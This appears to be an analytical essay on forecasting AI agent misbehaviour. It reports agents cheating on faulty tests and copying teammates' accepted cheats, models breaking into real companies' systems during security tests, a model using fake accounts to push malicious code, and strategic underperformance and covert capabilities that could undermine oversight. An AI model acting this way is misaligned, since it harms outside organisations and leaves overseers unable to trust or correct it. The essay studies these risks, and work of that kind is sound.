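An observer can predict the late version's behaviour in tasks like these much better by knowing what it thinks its grader rewards than by knowing only its abilities. Good behaviour while the model expects a grader to reward honesty is weak evidence of what it will do when it expects the grader to reward something else. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so the size of the effect may differ in other models or longer projects. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that a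 company would normally add before release.

### What a teammate's cheat changes

A model's choices can also change without more training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents puzzles from ImpossibleBench and let them see one another's work. Most of the 17 experiments used a model called GPT-5.6 Luna. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to stop and report a faulty test. The share of agents that cheated rose from 7 per cent when they worked alone to 94 per cent when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result.

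The accepted cheat might have added cheating to the agents' considered set by showing them a method they hadn't thought of, or it might have convinced them that cheating was acceptable. It didn't change whether cheating was feasible, because the agents had the same tools either way.

Some of the experiments help to separate these explanations. In one, agents had no cheat to copy but read a sentence saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In another, they saw a teammate's cheat but nothing about whether the system had accepted it. Together with two other conditions, these give the following numbers of cheats:

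| | Nothing about acceptance | Told that passing code is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat to copy | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat to copy | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Information about acceptance multiplies the odds of cheating by about 13 in the top row and 15 in the bottom row. A teammate's cheat multiplies the odds by about 29 in the left column and 34 in the right. Each therefore has a large effect without the other. The comparison is rough because the figures come from three experiments, and the agents in the top right cell worked alone while the others worked in teams.

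The top right cell also shows that many agents could work out how to cheat without an example, since 44 per cent did so once they knew that passing code would be accepted. Not knowing how to cheat therefore can't explain why such agents usually behave honestly.

A teammate's code shows an agent how to cheat and that someone else has broken the rule. To test the effect of the method alone, Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat with no author. Cheating rose from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, a much smaller effect than that of a teammate's code. But telling agents in the same experiment that the cheat came from a teammate and had been accepted made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were looking for permission. The kind of example also seems to matter. In other tests, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters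 in only 11 of 84.

Warnings give clearer evidence of a change in how agents choose, because agents can still see how to cheat after being warned. When the record contained one cheat and didn't show whether the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. A warning was much less effective when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

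Rejecting a cheat was less effective than warning about it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. When an AI reviewer judged the work instead, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

Seeing an accepted cheat therefore seems to have made the method easier to think of and made agents more willing to use it. It is less clear that their standards changed. "Accepted" can mean either that cheating is allowed or that it works, so some agents may have learned only that honesty wouldn't succeed. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14 per cent of agents cheated, even though nobody had shown them a cheat or approved one. None cheated after seeing an empty record. An experimenter could separate the two meanings by also accepting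 honest reports of the faulty test, since an agent that cheated only to get its work accepted would then have no reason to cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result might not hold for other Claude models or settings. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team whose automatic checks accept cheats. The experiments don't show how often a first cheat would appear in real work, because in most of them the researchers planted it. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. In networks of 256 agents that saw only their neighbours' work, cheating reached 30 per cent on one problem when honest agents gave no warnings, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

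### Security tests that reached real companies

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what to change, but in 2026 an accident changed the options of several Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, and a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September added a fourth. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

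The open connection made more plans feasible and changed the results of plans that were already feasible. An attack that would have harmed nobody in a simulation could now harm a real company. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But the connection didn't determine what the models did with it, and they did different things.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating that everything was simulated. An internal research model attacked neighbouring machines that it took to be part of the exercise, after the test system shut down the model's target. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was taking part. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the command didn't work.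 During the run, it tried to quit seven more times and also broke into someone else's systems.

To find out what had driven these choices, Anthropic restarted three of the models partway through their runs with edited evidence:

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | stronger signs that the systems were real | acknowledged this more often, but carried on about as often |
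| Mythos 5 | a plain statement that a system was on the live internet | always dropped its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the company was real | still engaged with it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice forbidding access | engaged with it in 23% of runs, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | a note from the operator forbidding access | stopped every time |
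| Internal model | permission to end a broken task without penalty | gave up every time, soon after losing its target |

The last row resembles the ImpossibleBench result for GPT-5 and o3. In both cases, models that had continued with an impossible task usually stopped when they had an approved way to stop.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers showed its outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described about 1 per cent of its evidence that way. At one point in the reruns, stronger signs of reality raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about the same as with weaker signs. A prediction that it would stop once it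 suspected the target was real would have been wrong nearly half the time.

A forecast for Opus 4.7 should therefore depend mostly on whether the model thinks it has permission. For Mythos 5, hints had little effect, and only an explicit statement made a reliable difference. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns if it came just before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if the model took three more turns in between. The internal model eventually recognised a real company and stopped by itself, but this was a poor guide to what it would usually do, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that moment.

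Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly saying that the situation was fake. The program running the simulation was also trying to provoke misbehaviour. The comparison suggests that the newer models are less reckless, but their rates in real systems could be much lower, or higher if they make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

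Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four. These figures don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because a model can't break into outside systems in a run that gives it no way to reach them. Isolating tests properly would prevent a repeat of the four incidents, but some work requires an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions, after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

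## How can a forecast of an AI agent's behaviour combine the two?

A forecaster can account for both what an agent can do and what it chooses to do by splitting an unwanted act into steps and estimating the chance of each.

Take an agent that writes code for a company, and suppose the unwanted act is switching off a security check that its code keeps failing. This happens if the agent's permissions leave the option open, the agent notices the option, it chooses to use it, and the attempt succeeds:

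$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{open})\,P(\text{notices} \mid \text{open})\,P(\text{chooses} \mid \text{open, notices})\,P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{open, notices, chooses}).$$

If the four chances are 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.8, the agent switches off the check on 0.8 per cent of tasks. Suppose the company then installs a more capable model that has the same propensity to do this, but notices the option 90 per cent of the time instead of 40, and succeeds in 95 per cent of its attempts instead of 80. The risk more than doubles, to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or about 2.1 per cent.

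A chance of 0.8 per cent per task adds up over many tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such act in 100 tasks is about 55 per cent. But a single setting may leave the option open on every task or on none, in which case the chance is about 40 per cent. The expected number of acts is 0.8 either way, but in the second case they all occur at companies with the wrong setting.

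### Why the factors can't be measured separately

Each factor has to apply to the cases that got through the earlier steps. Suppose half the tasks with the option open are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks the agent rarely looks for a way round the check, while on hard ones it gets stuck and looks around:

| | Notices the option | Chooses it, having noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 10% | 1% |
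| Hard tasks | 70% | 9% |
| Plain average | 40% | 5% |

The plain averages used above give a forecast of 0.8 per cent. But the agent is working on a hard task seven out of eight times that it notices the option. Its chance of choosing the option once it has noticed it is therefore 8 per cent, and the correct forecast is about 1.3 per cent.

The last factor has a similar problem. If a tester orders the agent to switch off every check, it may succeed 30 per cent of the time. An agent that acts only when it expects to get away with it could still succeed in 80 per cent of the attempts it chooses to make. Better security might make such an agent try less often without lowering its success rate per attempt.

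### Acts that nobody listed

The product covers only one act. To forecast misbehaviour in general, a forecaster has to list the possible acts and add up the expected number of times each will occur. The total leaves out any act missing from the list, however likely that act is.

Wrongly treating an option as closed has the same effect, because the first factor is then zero and so is the product. Before Anthropic's security tests reached real companies, a forecaster who trusted the description of the tests would have put the chance of an internet connection at zero. Measuring the models' propensities could not have corrected that forecast. The open connections were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access,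 including the one that contained the fourth incident.

A forecaster can estimate roughly how many possible acts are missing by asking two teams to list them independently. If one team lists 20 acts, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's acts. If its 15 acts are also half of all possible acts, the total is 30. Together the teams have listed 25 different acts, so about 5 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

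### Measuring what an agent can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability with a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, let the model attempt it, and fit a curve to the results. In a simple version of the curve, a model with a horizon of $h$ hours completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours with probability

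$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}.$$

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the simple curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 90 per cent chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 108-hour one.

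These figures are uncertain, partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, researchers timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 per cent. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30 per cent overestimate makes a forecast too early by less than two months.

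A bigger difficulty is that the tasks may not resemble the unwanted act. A model can work on METR's tasks openly, while an agent that wants to switch off a security check may also have to keep people from noticing. A model could be good at the programming but bad at hiding what it did.

A model that succeeds at a task once may not succeed every time. Suppose a model answers 97 per cent of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its errors fall on random questions each time, it will answer only about 86 per cent of the questions correctly five times in a row. If it gets the same questions wrong every time, the figure stays at 97 per cent.

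Whether one success in several tries is enough depends on what happens to the agent after a failure. If an act takes 20 steps and any mistake would expose the agent, an agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time succeeds about 54 per cent of the time. If it can keep trying without anyone noticing, a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt gives it about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the gap between capability and reliability protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now, though he doesn't expect the gap to last. The protection also depends on people noticing failed attempts and stopping the next one.

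### Measuring what an agent tends to do

Testers measure propensity by putting a model in the same situation many times and counting how often it takes each action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such a count for the test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11 to 35 per cent.

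The internet was open in every run, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often it would be open elsewhere. It already includes the chances that the agent notices an option, chooses it and has some effect, so a forecaster who multiplied it by a separate chance of noticing would count that step twice.

Rare acts take far more runs to measure than common ones. If an agent misbehaves in none of $n$ independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without misbehaviour. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, an agent would misbehave about 100 times in a million tasks.

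More runs don't help if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model does something harmful 5 per cent of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2 per cent. Tests can also overstate the rate, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulated security exercise, where the newer models did serious harm only after saying that the situation was fake.

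In the institute's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A forecast depends on which explanation is right, because better training should carry over at least partly to real work, while a model that behaves well because it has spotted a test may behave no better than Mythos 5 outside one.

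Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI incidents with METR, thinks researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies report alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

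The most direct check would be to use tests to forecast how often a model will perform an act, then release the model and count how often it does so in monitored use. But people can only count the incidents they detect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic found the unintended internet access in its tests only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Few recorded incidents may therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that its monitors miss a lot.

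### Can't or doesn't?

A low score on a capability test may mean that a model can't do the task, or that it can but doesn't. Suppose two models each complete a difficult computer attack in 10 per cent of runs:

| | Makes a real attempt | Succeeds when it does | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 12.5% | 80% | 10% |

If something made both models try every time, Model A would still score 10 per cent and Model B would score 80 per cent. A company that mistook Model B for Model A would think it was protected by the model's weakness, and would not realise that the protection depended on the model's reluctance to try.

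Offering a reward won't reliably show whether a model lacks skill or effort, but testers can train it briefly on similar tasks. If a handful of examples raises its score sharply, the model probably had most of the skill already. Testers can also look for signs of low effort in its written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI reviewer to read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The reviewer also found many cases of cheating.

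This method works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. It may also miss a model that tries less hard without planning to. Mowshowitz expects developers to catch deliberate underperformance eventually, but thinks underperformance from lack of motivation is harder to catch and already happens to some extent.

### Changing motives and limiting options

A developer can lower the forecast by changing different factors. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) distinguishes between shaping an AI's motives and controlling its options. Elsewhere, Carlsmith roughly calls these "alignment" and "control". In the example of the security check, training the agent to respect such checks lowers the chance that it chooses to switch one off. Removing its permission lowers the chance that the option is open, and adding a guard that restores the check lowers the chance that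 the attempt succeeds.

Halving any one factor halves the product, so the arithmetic doesn't favour either approach. The two approaches fail in different circumstances. Removing a permission works even if the agent is strongly inclined to switch off the check, but it doesn't prevent acts that the developer didn't foresee. A general reluctance to break rules can prevent those too, provided it carries over to new situations. Broad limits, such as having no internet connection, also block many unforeseen acts, but they stop the agent from doing useful work online.

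Using both approaches is safest when one is likely to work if the other fails. Suppose training makes the agent a tenth as likely to choose the act, and a guard makes a typical attempt a tenth as likely to succeed. Together they make a successful act 100 times less likely only if the guard works as well on the remaining attempts as on typical ones. If the remaining attempts all come from runs in which the agent has found a way past the guard, the guard barely helps and the reduction is closer to tenfold.

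### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic multiplies factors in much the same way in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July 2026. One part of the report considers the risk that a misaligned model could use its access inside an organisation to make a catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with safety research. *Misaligned* roughly means that the model's reasoning is unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable, rather than honestly mistaken.

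*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the calculation. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers the probability that it occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The risk is the product of the three. The argument depends on different factors for different kinds:

- Researchers have already seen some misalignment in these models, so for known kinds Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that people would probably prevent it.
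- Severe misalignment that affects a wide range of situations could exist without anyone having found it. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely, but is less confident that people would prevent the harm.
- Severe misalignment could also appear only in particular situations. Anthropic argues, with less confidence, that the expected harm is low, partly because current models aren't capable enough to get everything right that a catastrophe would require.

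Many of these judgments depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, which would let them undermine the oversight that developers use to detect misbehaviour. If that claim is wrong, several factors rise together, and multiplying their averages gives a figure that is too low. For illustration, suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having strong covert capabilities, and that three factors are each 0.5 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. The correct product is

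$$0.9 \times 0.1^3 + 0.1 \times 0.5^3 = 0.0134.$$

Each factor averages 0.14, so multiplying the three averages gives about 0.0027, which understates the risk about fivefold. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

Anthropic also has to deal with acts it hasn't listed. It describes eight pathways to catastrophe, including planting backdoors in code for future models and a model copying itself to outside computers. It covers all other pathways with a separate risk term, which it also judges to be low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument for this unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of other pathways. Mowshowitz adds that a company's handling of eight threats it prepared for reveals little about how it would handle one it hadn't thought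 of. He is right that the listed threats are a biased sample, although the list still helps developers decide what to guard against.

Anthropic concludes overall that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. It had previously rated this risk "very low". In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its security tests.

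Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

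METR described the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change before publication. The reviewers' doubts about the safeguards are therefore a reason to want better evidence, but don't show the models were misaligned.

If a rating is low mainly because of limited capability, it can stop being valid as models improve, even if their propensities stay the same. For example, on the simple curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 20 per cent of the time at an act that would take a skilled person 108 hours. Two doublings of the horizon, which would take about seven months at the pace METR reports, would raise that to 50 per cent. Real sabotage may not follow this curve, but a forecast of this kind needs an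 expiry date or a level of capability at which someone repeats the assessment. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger.

The pace of progress may change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A warning can also come too late if assessments take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the review appeared.
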